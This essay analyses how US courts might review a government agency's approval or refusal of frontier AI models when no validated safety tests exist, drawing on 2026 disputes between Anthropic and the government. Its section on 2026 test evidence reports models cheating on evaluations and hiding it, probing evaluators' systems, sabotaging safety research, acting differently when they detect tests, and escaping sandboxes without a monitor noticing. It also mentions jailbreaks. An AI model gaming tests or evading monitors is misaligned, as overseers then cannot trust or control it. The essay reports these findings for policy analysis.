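# Judicial review of AI approval decisions made without validated test criteria

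## The decision a court would be asked to review

In judicial review, courts examine the actions of government agencies and set aside decisions that break the law. In the United States, most of it takes place under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies must act and how courts check them. Businesses use judicial review to challenge licence refusals and safety rules, and campaign groups use it to challenge approvals they think are too lax.

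Researchers and legislators have proposed bringing AI under the same kind of control. A government agency would examine each new frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached) and decide whether the developer may release it. But there is no agreed way to show that a frontier model is safe, as there is for showing that an aircraft wing will hold. If the agency refused a model and the developer challenged the refusal in court, both sides would have to argue without a recognised measure of danger.

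### What the agency would decide

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the lawsuits that AI regulation might provoke, uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company must satisfy the government that its product is safe, through testing, threat modelling and analysis, before it may develop or sell it. The government could require approval before the developer trains the model, before it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it), or before it opens an API (the interface through which customers use a model that stays on the developer's computers). Mark and Scher borrow from the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacture of copies, and from the Food and Drug Administration, which follows a drug from laboratory work through clinical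 trials to monitoring after sale.

At each checkpoint the agency could approve the model, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as limiting it to vetted customers or requiring the developer to monitor for misuse. The agency would also want emergency power to suspend a model already in use that turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought. Suspension works only while the developer still controls the model. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio with guidance from more than 100 experts. The agency could therefore reverse a mistaken refusal to allow a public release of weights, but not a mistaken approval.

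No US agency holds these powers over AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), test models before release, but only because developers let them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that this testing achieves little if the testers cannot verify that a model is safe and the company need not listen to them. Mark and Scher conclude that an agency could get licensing powers only from new legislation. Congress has not passed any, though bills such as the FRONTIER Act would give the government a larger role. The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline did not come from a licensing agency.

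### What a validated test would look like

Validated test criteria are tests shown to give repeatable results and to predict real-world harm, with a justified pass mark. A test can meet any one of these requirements and fail the others.

Repeatability means that two competent teams who test the same model by the same written method get the same result, within a margin they can state. Without it, whether a model is approved depends on who ran the test.

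A perfectly repeatable test may still measure the wrong thing. A multiple-choice virology exam might give steady scores year after year without showing whether high-scoring models enable more people to do harm. Only evidence from outside the exam could settle that question, and for catastrophic risks such evidence is almost inevitably scarce, because waiting for disasters to happen is not an acceptable way to collect it.

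The pass mark determines whether a score leads to approval. Even if a test showed beyond dispute that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by 10 percentage points, someone would still have to decide whether that increase is too large, and explain why. Scientists can help, for instance by estimating how many people are likely to attempt the task and how much damage each success would do. But Congress or the agency has to decide how much risk the public should bear in return for the model's benefits, because that is a policy judgement.

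### What AI tests can show in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, describes weaknesses under each of these headings. Repeatability is weakest in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they run and whether the model can use tools, and some researchers doubt that the method gives reproducible results. A red team that finds nothing also doesn't show that the risk is low, because testers with limited access or resources often miss faults.

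The larger problem is predicting what a model will do after release. The same review describes an "evaluation gap" between a model's performance in tests before release and what it does in the world. Some benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) do not measure the skill they claim to measure, because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Others fail to detect harm. In one experiment, models retrained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Tests also cover only the failures that testers think of, and a change as simple as putting a harmful request into the past tense can get round a model's safety training.

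Evidence from 2026 has mostly added to the difficulty. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most did not acknowledge it when the testers asked. AISI treats its counts as minimum figures because its detection software may have missed cases. In the starkest example, a configuration error had made the task impossible to solve. The model wrote code, ran it on an outside service on the open internet and tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems, triggering a security alert. An agency would need to know whether a high score on such tasks reflects skill at hacking or skill at cheating on the test.

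Models can also often tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, warned in May that a model that can deceive and recognise a test could look harmless under evaluation and act differently once released. It also warned that outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify developers' safety claims without deeper access, including to models' internal workings. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gave results from its pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

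That number is easy to over-interpret, because a model can raise the possibility of a test in its reasoning without concluding that it is in one or changing its behaviour. Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring a change in behaviour. The company scored transcripts of automated safety audits from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, where 6 or more meant that readings of the model's internal state connected the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, against 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much the awareness affected the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a regulator could not correct a test result for evaluation awareness.

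*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models acted as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It lists evaluation awareness and the narrow range of scenarios among its limitations. In another set of AISI tests, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued a sabotage attempt 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution about these results because its techniques "remain in development". An agency could use such rates to rank models, but it could not convert them into a probability of harm.

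An agency with weak pre-release tests will be tempted to approve models on condition that someone monitors them afterwards. The December findings bear on that option too, at least where the danger comes from the AI system's own actions and not from its users. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网 gives the figures for one experiment, in which models tried to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The experiment used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched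 off, the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

No pass mark exists that a regulator could adopt. The *International AI Safety Report* found no established way to validate developers' pre-release decisions about how much risk to accept. It also found that computer scientists cannot yet give the robust numerical assurances that mature safety-critical industries often require. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call the need for better measuring tools urgent. Without such tools, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A licensing agency would face similarly inconclusive results, and a judge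 might then have to review its decision.

### The Administrative Procedure Act in outline

The APA divides most agency decisions into rules and adjudications. An agency makes a rule to set a standard for everyone it regulates, usually after publishing a draft and inviting comments, and uses an adjudication to decide a particular party's case. *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)* (2024), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service (CRS), classes the award or denial of a licence as an adjudication. The statute's definition of "agency action", quoted in CRS's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), also includes sanctions and failures to act. Approving, refusing, restricting or suspending a single AI model would therefore ordinarily be an adjudication, while a regulation that restricted every model above a certain test score would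 be a rule. An agency without a validated test may have no such rule to apply, and may have to work out its standard one model at a time.

A court reviewing the agency's decision normally considers only the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it decided, and the reasons the agency gave at the time. Exceptions are narrow, such as when the record is too deficient for judges to review the decision or when there is a strong showing of bad faith by officials. If a developer finished a better experiment a month after the refusal, the court would ordinarily not consider it, even if it supported the developer's case.

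Section 706 of the APA lists the grounds on which a court sets aside an agency's decision. The usual ground for factual findings and discretionary choices is that the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and explained its decision satisfactorily, and they may not substitute their own judgement for the agency's. If a statute requires the agency to decide on the record of a formal, trial-like hearing, the court instead asks whether substantial evidence supports the findings. Substantial evidence means "more than a scintilla", and evidence can meet the standard even when a reasonable person could interpret it differently. The standard for an AI licence would depend largely on the procedure Congress wrote into the licensing statute, since the APA supplies only default rules.

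Judges defer much less on questions of law. They decide for themselves what a statute means, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* they can no longer defer to an agency's reading of ambiguous words. They also check for themselves whether the agency followed the required procedure. A mistake does not automatically undo a decision, because the challenger generally has to show that the error caused harm. When an agency unlawfully delays a decision on an application, a court can order it to decide but cannot dictate the answer.

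### Model M

The case of Model M, including its figures, is invented. Suppose that Congress has created a licensing agency for frontier models and that a developer applies to release Model M. The agency fears that the model could help untrained people do dangerous biology. It recruits 60 volunteers and splits them at random into two groups of 30. Everyone attempts the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, but only one group may use the model. In that group 12 people succeed, compared with 7 in the other.

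The success rates are 12/30 = 0.400 and 7/30 = 0.233, so the gap is 0.167, or about 17 percentage points. With groups this small, luck could account for a good part of it. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one such trial to the next, is

√(0.400 × 0.600 / 30 + 0.233 × 0.767 / 30) = √(0.00800 + 0.00596) ≈ 0.118

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result:

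0.167 ± 1.96 × 0.118 = 0.167 ± 0.232

That gives a range of about −6 to +40 points. If the agency repeated the trial many times and recalculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The data are compatible with a model that gives no help, and also with one that raises a novice's chances from roughly one in four to more than one in two. Even if the model had no effect and the same 19 people would have succeeded anyway, randomly splitting the 60 participants into two groups of 30 would produce a gap of at least five successes, the gap observed here, about 27% of the time.

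On this evidence the agency might refuse to let the developer release Model M, on the ground that the trial cannot rule out a large increase in the number of people able to do serious harm. The developer would reply that the trial has not shown any increase. Alternatively, the agency might allow release only to vetted customers, who would use the model on the developer's own servers and have their use monitored. The developer might object to that as well, since the only evidence for the restrictions is the same trial of 60 volunteers.

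The agency could narrow the interval by running a bigger trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 17 points, it would need roughly 120 volunteers in each group, four times as many as it had. Even then, nobody would have decided how large a gap is too large, and the agency would not know whether success at a harmless stand-in task predicts success at the real one, or whether Model M had given poorer help because it recognised the trial as a test.

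## Whether a court can hear the case at all

If the agency refused Model M and the developer sued, the government's lawyers would first look for a reason the court should not hear the case, before any argument about the 60 volunteers. There are several possible reasons under US law. The decision may not be final, the agency may have since withdrawn it, or Congress may have exempted it from review. The decision may not have injured the plaintiff, or the plaintiff may have sued in the wrong court. Any one of these objections can end a suit before the court considers whether the agency was right about the model.

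Two disputes between Anthropic and the US government raised most of these objections in 2026. One began with an export order, and the other with the Pentagon's decision to treat the company as a security risk. They are probably the closest US courts have come to reviewing a government decision to block a frontier model.

### The June 2026 order

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026. It told the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models at the time, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

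Commerce had used an "is informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US system of export controls, mostly through published rules about what companies may not send abroad without a licence. An "is informed" letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, privately and without public comment. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, which calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

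David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and repair its flaws. It said that the vulnerabilities this exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak added to what an attacker could already do, and they had no validated test criteria to settle the question.

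They also had reason to disagree about the law. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles a model's weights fits this rule fairly well, but a customer fits it badly, because the customer only sends questions to Anthropic's servers and gets back answers, while the weights stay where they are. According to the law firm briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026), BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the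 power.

Commerce could reply that access to a frontier model gives away more than access to ordinary software, because a rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own system on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the machine-readable version of a program, yet the export rules do not treat showing object code to a foreign national as a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's individual answers might instead be controlled "technology" if they contain information needed to build, say, tools for cyberattacks. But Commerce imposed its licence requirement on the models and did not name any controlled items that their answers would help anyone build.

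Commerce cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports for "military-intelligence" use in a set of countries that includes China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

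On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent another letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. Commerce lifted the control on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it and before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

### Final agency action

Under the APA, a court normally reviews only final agency action. The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and legal consequences follow from it, and judges still use that test. A refusal to license Model M would easily meet it, as would an approval with binding conditions. If the agency instead wrote that 60 volunteers were too few and that it would wait for a trial with 240, it would not yet have decided anything. The developer could claim unreasonable delay but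 could not challenge the agency's view of the evidence.

An agency cannot avoid review just by acting informally. A recent example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025. The department wanted a contract permitting "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, also in a post, directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

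When Anthropic sued, the government argued that the ban on contractors was not final action, because Hegseth plainly had no authority to issue it and could not have meant it literally. Judge Rita Lin rejected this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth headed the department, and his post took effect at once and carried an implied threat to contractors who ignored it. She reasoned that if lack of authority made an action non-final, nobody could use the APA to challenge an agency for exceeding its authority. Among the agencies that had reacted to the president's post, she found that eight, including the Treasury and the State Department, had issued final orders to stop using Claude. Five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had taken steps in that direction, but the record did not show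 that they had finished deciding.

By this reasoning, the June letter was also final, because the licence requirement applied as soon as Anthropic received it. If an AI agency publicly told a developer not to release a model, that instruction would probably be final too, even if the agency had never opened a formal proceeding.

### Who may sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means it has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury that the challenged decision causes and that a court could remedy. A developer whose model the agency refuses easily meets this test, but it may still choose not to sue. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two cities but did not sue over the June order, and told reporters that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. A company that will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model has an obvious reason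 to negotiate.

One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. Legion, a San Jose maker of drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed its complaint in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion's development team includes Canadians working from Canada, and that the company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. The government could reply that Anthropic, not Commerce, cut off Legion's American staff, but that reply is weak. The letter covered the Canadians directly, and courts accept an injury that passes through a third party when the third party's reaction was predictable.

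The Supreme Court was similarly generous to business partners in *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to let Reynolds market some of its e-cigarettes. The tobacco statute lets "any person adversely affected" by such a refusal challenge it. The Court held, seven to two, that this included shops that wanted to sell the products, because they either lost the sales or risked penalties if they sold anyway. If Congress used the same words in an AI licensing law, customers like Legion could probably challenge a refusal, and so could a cloud company that had planned to offer the model.

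People who think the agency has been too lenient have a much harder time establishing standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged FDA decisions that had made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. They neither prescribed nor took the drug, but argued that more women would come to their emergency rooms with complications, forcing doctors to take part in abortions against their conscience or neglect other patients. The Court unanimously found no standing. Federal law already protected doctors who refused on grounds of conscience, and the other claimed links between the FDA's decisions and harm to the doctors were too speculative. The associations also could not establish an injury by spending their own money to oppose the drug.

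A campaign group that objected to the approval of a dangerous AI model would have a similar problem, since its members would mostly fear a disaster that someone else might cause with the model's help. Courts sometimes accept a risk as an injury. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, allowed an environmental group to challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying chemical. An expert had put the added lifetime risk of skin cancer at about 1 in 200,000 per person, so the group could expect a few of its nearly half a million members to fall ill. The next year, in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA*, the same court said that a plaintiff relying on risk must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm.

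Nobody could produce a risk estimate for Model M, because even a conclusive trial would not show how many people would attempt an attack or whom they would hurt. The lack of validated test criteria therefore makes it harder for members of the public to get a court to hear their case, while a developer needs no risk estimate to show that a refusal has cost it money.

A rival developer could probably show that the approval of another firm's model injured it, because the D.C. Circuit recognises an injury when an agency lifts a restriction on a competitor. But it would also have to show that its complaint falls within the "zone of interests" that the statute covers, and judges might doubt that Congress passed an AI safety law to protect one developer from another.

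### The right court, and the two supply-chain rulings

A suit under the APA starts in a federal district court unless Congress has sent it elsewhere, and Congress often sends licensing disputes straight to a court of appeals. Anthropic had to use both routes because Hegseth's formal determination of 3 March rested on two statutes. It challenged the designation under section 3252 of title 10, which concerns defence systems, in the district court in San Francisco. Only the D.C. Circuit could review the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, so Anthropic petitioned that court on 9 March, the same day it sued in California (Anthropic, 2026).

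The two courts disagreed early on. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, weighing what it called a contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference with military procurement during an armed conflict. The judges did agree to hear the case quickly, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

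In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin reviewed Anthropic's APA claims under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, which puts the burden on the challenger. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found that the designation failed even with "maximum deference". Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found nothing in the record to suggest that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its distrust of the company was the only reason specific to Anthropic. She found signs that the official reasons were a pretext and set the designation aside.

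Anthropic's constitutional claim of retaliation for its speech called for a different test, which was harder for the government to meet. Once the company had shown that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken them anyway. Judge Lin held that the government had not proved this.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 Act requires the court to set aside a designation that is arbitrary or capricious or lacks substantial support in the record, so its standard as written was close to Judge Lin's. The majority stressed that judges owe "more deference" when an agency assesses threats to national security. It found "ample support" for the department's conclusion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.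 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The wording of the 2018 Act mattered at least as much. Section 3252 refers to an adversary, but the Act covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no need for bad intent. On that reading, a supplier could be a risk because of contract terms it openly insisted on. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling confuses ordinary licensing terms with sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar objection in dissent. She thought Congress was concerned with deception by "nefarious actors".

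On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's words described a different threat. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

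The rulings are an uncertain guide to a licensing case. Both concern the government's choice of its own suppliers, which it has wide freedom to make, and neither court had to evaluate a test of what Claude could do. But they show how much can depend on which court a statute names. Congress could avoid such a split in an AI law by sending every challenge to one court. It could also let companies choose the court, as the tobacco statute does. Reynolds is based in North Carolina, but it sued in the Fifth Circuit alongside a Texas shop and a Mississippi trade group, whose states that circuit covers. The Supreme Court left open whether each challenger needs its own connection to the chosen court.

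A review statute may also limit who can sue under it. Challenges to nuclear licences go to the courts of appeals, and only a "party aggrieved" may bring one. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a landowning company objected to a licence to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. Texas had only submitted comments, and the Commission had turned down the company's request to join the proceeding. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that neither was a party, so neither could challenge the licence in court. Under an AI law modelled on the nuclear one, a safety group would have to be admitted to the agency's proceeding before it could challenge an approval in court.

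### When the decision has gone away

Federal courts decide live disputes, and a case becomes moot if nothing remains for the judge to remedy. Legion had asked the court to cancel the June directive and, in the meantime, to stop the government from enforcing it. The suit probably became moot a week after it began, when Commerce lifted the control and there was nothing left to enforce. No ruling appears to have been reported since.

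Legion could invoke the voluntary cessation rule, under which a defendant cannot defeat a suit simply by stopping the conduct, because it could start again once the case is over. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and declared that it would not put him back on the basis of the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough to end the case, because the government could still list him again for similar conduct in future. Judge Lin relied on the same principle when the government said that it had stopped some of the measures against Anthropic, noting that it still defended them and had refused to agree to an order forbidding them. Commerce could also send another letter about another model at any time. Legion would have difficulty showing that it, and not just any customer of any AI company, could reasonably expect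 to be harmed again.

The other answer is an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". It applies when the challenged action is too short to litigate and the same plaintiff is likely to face it again. An 18-day order is certainly too short, since the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide Anthropic's petition even on an expedited schedule.

The same problem could arise even if the government did not change its mind. A developer that challenged the refusal of Model M might replace the model with a better one before the judges ruled. The developer could then argue that the agency would hold the new model to the same standard. That argument would be stronger if the agency had refused Model M under a general policy than if it had relied only on the trial of 60 volunteers.

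### Decisions that Congress has exempted

Courts presume that they may review agency action, but Congress can remove that power, and it removed most of it in the Export Control Reform Act. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts functions exercised under the Act from the APA's main provisions on rule-making, hearings and judicial review. A challenger to an export order therefore cannot bring the ordinary claims that Commerce ignored evidence about the jailbreak or failed to explain why it had covered nationals of every country.

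A court can still hear a narrower claim, that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. The leading case is *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), in which the delivery company challenged export rules that made it liable for illegal shipments even if it did not know what was in the packages. Commerce argued that section 4821 blocked the suit entirely. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed. He reasoned that Congress had excluded review under the APA but had not mentioned judicial review in general, and that courts were reviewing claims that officials had exceeded their powers long before the APA existed.

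FedEx still lost, because a challenger making such a claim must show that the agency patently misread the statute or violated a specific and unambiguous command in it. One provision of the Act penalises anyone who transports goods knowing that a violation will occur, and another, which does not mention knowledge, penalises aiding a violation. FedEx argued that Commerce could use only the first against a carrier. Judge Bates thought there was a strong case for treating FedEx's work as transport, but he did not find Commerce's reading patently wrong. The D.C. Circuit affirmed in 2022.

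The Supreme Court has since made the standard even stricter in the Texas nuclear case. After finding that the challengers were not parties, the justices considered whether the challengers could instead claim that the Commission had exceeded its powers. The majority said such claims rarely succeed. The agency must have violated a specific prohibition in a statute, and the claim is unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate route to court or has closed off every other form of review.

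Legion alleges that the June directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (a separate law under which presidents impose sanctions) and the APA. Its best argument on the merits is that using a model over the internet is not an export. Against an ordinary regulator, Legion would only have to persuade a judge that this was the better reading of the statute, and it could add that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for a decision of such economic importance. But to show that Commerce exceeded its powers, Legion would need to identify a prohibition that Commerce had broken. The old advisory opinions would not be enough, because they are the bureau's own views, not commands from Congress.

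Section 4817 is more promising. Congress tied interim controls to technologies that officials from several departments have identified as essential to national security, and it required public comment as part of the identification process. If Commerce never put frontier models through that process, a challenger could argue that it disregarded an explicit instruction. Commerce would reply that Congress allowed it to act quickly by informing a single company, and that its second legal ground needed no such process. Neither side would win easily, but the argument would be about the procedure Congress required, so the court would not have to judge how dangerous Fable 5 was.

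Constitutional claims also remain available. Judge Bates ruled on the merits of FedEx's claim that the rules violated due process, but rejected it because the rules only had to be rationally related to a legitimate aim. A claim of retaliation for speech would receive closer scrutiny, as it did in California. Anthropic might have made such a claim in June, given its dispute with the Pentagon and reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, but it would have had to prove the government's motive.

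Other exemptions are less complete than they look. Section 3252 bars court review of certain actions when the government limits disclosure of its determination. Before Judge Lin ruled, Lawfare published an argument that the bar might protect only the decision to keep information secret, not the finding of risk. In the end, the government filed its whole record publicly, and Judge Lin decided the case.

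### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the June letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary arrangement for AI companies to work with the government on releasing frontier models. The arrangement relies on classified benchmarks. On 26 June another developer said it had shown the government its next models and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. It called this a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process. By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and says the public does not know, among other things, which models it covers.

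A court would have trouble finding anything in this arrangement to review under the APA. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Act, so a challenger would have to sue the officials who carry out the order. If those officials test a model and advise its developer to wait, their advice is not final action because the developer is legally free to ignore it. A developer that agrees to wait will also struggle to blame the government for its losses, and a customer who wants the model sooner would have to prove that official pressure rather than the developer's own caution caused the delay. Even a final decision might be unreviewable, because the APA does not cover matters that the law leaves entirely to an agency's discretion. If no statute sets out when a model is safe enough, a judge has little to measure the decision against.

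The position would change if officials penalized refusal. Judge Lin held that Hegseth's post was final partly because contractors could lose business by ignoring it, and a threat to punish a developer for releasing a model without permission might meet the same test. The Supreme Court's decision in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which she also cited, allows a First Amendment claim when officials threaten private businesses to suppress speech, though courts have yet to settle how far releasing an AI model counts as speech. Much would depend on the penalty. If the government dropped the developer as a supplier, the supply-chain cases suggest that a court would hear the complaint. If it sent another "is informed" letter, section 4821 would apply, and the developer might never learn how its model had scored on the classified benchmarks.

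## Who decides what the statute means after Chevron

If a court hears the Model M developer's case, it must settle what the licensing statute means before it can decide whether the agency obeyed it. Suppose the statute lets the agency refuse any model that "presents a catastrophic risk". The agency thinks this covers a model if tests cannot rule out that it would help novices make a biological weapon. The developer thinks the agency must show that the model probably would. When a trial is as inconclusive as the one with 60 volunteers, the choice between these readings could decide the case. In 2024 the Supreme Court changed who makes that choice.

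### Chevron's two steps

For forty years the agency often made that choice, under a rule from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources", and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had decided to treat a whole industrial plant as a single source, as if it sat under a bubble with one vent. A company could alter one boiler without a permit as long as the plant's total emissions did not rise. An environmental group objected that this weakened the law.

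The Supreme Court sided with EPA and set out a two-step method. At step one, judges used the ordinary tools of interpretation to see whether Congress had answered the precise question. If it had, they applied that answer whatever the agency thought. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they moved to step two and had to accept any permissible agency reading, even if they would have read the words differently. The Court later justified this by presuming that when Congress left a gap in a statute, it meant the agency to fill it.

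Bullock (2024), in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, describes how Chevron deference worked in a case about electric motors. Congress had empowered the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that a motor of more than one horsepower is not small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the standards without deciding for itself whether a three-horsepower motor is small.

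### The best reading

The Supreme Court overruled Chevron by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether a fisheries agency could make boat owners pay for the observers they had to carry. Chief Justice Roberts relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law" and prescribes deferential review for an agency's policy choices and fact-finding but not for its interpretation of the law. He reasoned that a statute has a single best reading, which judges must find for themselves even when the subject is technical. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron remain good law.

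Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency. The Supreme Court gave three examples. Congress may expressly tell an agency to define a term, as when it required the nuclear industry to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. It may authorize an agency to fill in the details of a scheme. Or it may use a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that leaves room for judgement. Judges then determine the limits of the agency's discretion and check that it reasoned properly within them.

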